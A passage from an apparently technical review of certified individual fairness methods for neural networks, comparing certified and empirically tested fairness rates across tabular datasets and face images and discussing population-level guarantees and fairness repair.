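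| Category | Adult | 79.9 | 100 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Category | Compas | 90.9 | 100 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| Category | Crime | 78.3 | 100 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Category | German | 88.5 | 100 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| Category | Health | 64.1 | 99.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Category | Law School | 25.6 | 51.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Category + noise | Adult | 47.5 | 97.6 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Category + noise | Compas | 30.9 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
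| Category + noise | Crime | 6.2 | 63.3 | 84.4 | 81.5 |
| Category + noise | German | 68.0 | 95.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Category + noise | Health | 24.7 | 97.3 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Category + noise | Law School | 11.6 | 28.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Conditional | Adult | 49.3 | 94.6 | 83.0 | 80.9 |
| Conditional | German | 65.0 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| Conditional | Law School | 46.4 | 62.6 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| Rank | Law School | 56.5 | 76.9 | 84.2 | 84.2 |

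Ruoss and colleagues report verified rates but no attack pass rates, so they did not measure the gap between the two. Since no pass rate can exceed 100%, the gap after DL2 training is zero in the four cases with full certification and at most 5.4 percentage points in 13 of the 22 cases. For Law School with category + noise, it could be as large as 71.1 points.

A table in *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) lists "empirical" fairness rates on Law School of 25.6% for ordinary training and 51.1% for the method of Ruoss and colleagues. These exactly match the certified rates above, so they are probably copies of those rates rather than the missing test results.

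The high certified rate on German with category + noise is nearly worthless. A model that gives everyone the same decision is perfectly fair under any of these rules, and the DL2 model predicts no better than such a model. Its accuracy is 70.0%, compared with 71.0% for always predicting the more common class. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 49.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the other data sets, balanced accuracy fell by at most 4.4 points.

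The rates for ordinary training probably understate how fair those models were. Under the category rule, each person in Adult and German has one similar person, with the same record but the other gender, so comparing the model's decisions on the two records shows whether that person is treated fairly, without a verifier. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) made this check on other ordinary networks for the same two data sets and found unfair treatment of 2.7% and 2.6% of people. Ruoss and colleagues could not certify 20.1% and 11.5%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that many people without certificates were treated fairly. Part of DL2's gain would then come from making the boxes smaller and the proofs easier, rather than from removing unfair decisions.

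### Why so many proofs succeeded

The certified rate depends most clearly on how much the region allows to vary. After DL2 training, adding noise to the category rule lowers the rate from 100% to 63.3% on Crime and from 100% to 75.6% on Compas. The tolerance for each attribute is about 0.3 standard deviations, similar to an ε of 0.1 on MNIST, but the MNIST tolerance applies to 784 pixels at once.

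The number of inputs matters partly for the same reason. Crime has around a hundred numerical attributes for each community, and its certified rate under the noise rule is the lowest. But Law School has only a few numerical attributes and does almost as badly, so having few inputs does not guarantee a high certified rate. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the Law School result to the small weight of its fairness loss, 0.1 compared with 10 on Adult, Crime and German.

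The proofs were fast because the encoders were small. Most had one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and the average check took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds depending on the data set, so timeouts can hardly have affected the results. With a larger encoder for Adult under the noise rule, which had 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs, the exact solver certified 92.6% of people, down from 97.8%, and took 31.9 seconds per person. A faster method with looser bounds certified 91.4% in 1.13 seconds. Even the larger encoder is small by current standards, but this test suggests size affected the running time much more than the certified rate. Law School's encoder had no hidden layer and still had the lowest certified rates under two of the three rules that all six data sets share.

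On Health with category + noise, replacing the logistic regression classifier with a network of two hidden layers reduced the certified rate from 97.3% to 34%. Training that network adversarially raised the rate to 70.8%.

The encoder's specification is also simple, because d ≤ δ is a list of limits joined by "and". The conditional rule contains an "or", and its certified rates are only 1.0 to 6.6 points below those of the noise rule, but this is a weak test of how certification handles an "or". Fixing x determines which side of the threshold the person is on, so only one half of the "or" can apply. The "or" also concerns who counts as similar, not what the network must output. The results therefore offer little evidence about specifications such as Exactly-One on the dice, which the network can satisfy in several ways.

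### Faces: a gap without many missed violations

Some of the same researchers extended the method to photographs in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021), which reports both test results and certified rates. They used a generative model to vary a face's skin tone, apparent age or hair colour. When only one attribute varies, the similar faces form a line segment in the generative model's internal space. The training loss is the largest distance between the representation of the original face and those of ten random points on the segment. It has no threshold δ, so it doesn't go flat once the representations are close enough.

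An exact MILP would be too slow for these networks. Peychev and colleagues instead use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise many times, takes the typical result, and derives a certificate that holds with a probability of at least 98.9%. Their simplest test checks whether the two ends of the segment get the same decision as the original face. The task is to recognise smiling:

| Attributes varied | Training | Passed the endpoint test | Certified |
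|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Ordinary | 78.4 | 0.6 |
| Skin tone | Extra images of similar faces | 90.1 | 12.2 |
| Skin tone | Distance loss | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| Skin tone, age, hair | Ordinary | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Skin tone, age, hair | Extra images of similar faces | 87.4 | 3.6 |
| Skin tone, age, hair | Distance loss | 96.9 | 86.5 |

For skin tone, the gap between the test result and the certified rate is 77.8 points after ordinary training and 1.6 after training with the distance loss. The larger gap looks like the one on MNIST in 2025 but probably has a different cause. Testing only the two endpoints of a line segment is crude, but it is unlikely to miss many violations. When Peychev and colleagues tested nine points per segment on a separate ordinary classifier, 75.2% of faces passed. The true rate for the ordinary model is therefore probably much closer to 78% than to 0.6%, which would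 mean that most of its gap comes from certificates that failed on fair decisions. The distance loss raised the test result by 21 points and the certified rate by 97 points.

The certificates are probabilistic, so a test can contradict one. This happened for a single face in 8 of the 150 combinations of model, task, attribute and random seed.

### From certified individuals to whole populations

Ruoss and colleagues certify one person at a time, so the model may still be unfair to people nobody has checked. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, raise this objection and use a MILP to bound the difference in output over every pair of similar people in the input space. They also train with a loss that penalises the largest such difference around each training point. They report that this gives much stronger guarantees than a competing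 training method but takes more computation.

A yes-or-no rule for the whole input space is harder to satisfy. Zhang and Sun cite an earlier test of 25 ordinary classifiers in which the verifier Fairify found 19 unfair, could not decide 6 and proved none fair. Their own method uses no fairness loss. It starts from a nearly constant network that Fairify can prove fair, and randomises the sensitive attribute during training to preserve fairness. But their theorem concerns the expected update, and an actual update can deviate from it. They report Fairify results only for the starting networks, so running Fairify on the trained networks would be a more convincing check.

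According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), fairness audits of large models typically rely on heuristic tests because exact methods, which produce certificates, face size limits.

Ma and colleagues compare their method, ProF, with GRFT, whose loss reduces the difference in output between sampled pairs of similar people. ProF's loss instead narrows interval bounds on the network's internal features, computed over all of S(x). A MILP then finds a small change to the last layer that guarantees fairness for 100 chosen people.

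An exact check of those 100 people found unfair treatment in 9.22% of cases before repair, 2.78% after GRFT and none after ProF, averaged over nine combinations of data set and sensitive attribute. Of the 25 cases that remained after GRFT, 23 involved age, which has many possible values, so a sample can miss some. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of the sampled pairs still violated the rule, so some of the 25 may be known violations that GRFT failed to fix. ProF also reduced accuracy less, by 2.3 points compared with 3.3. Its guarantee covers only the 100 people, and on the full data sets 0.43% of people still received unfair treatment, compared with 3.02% after GRFT.
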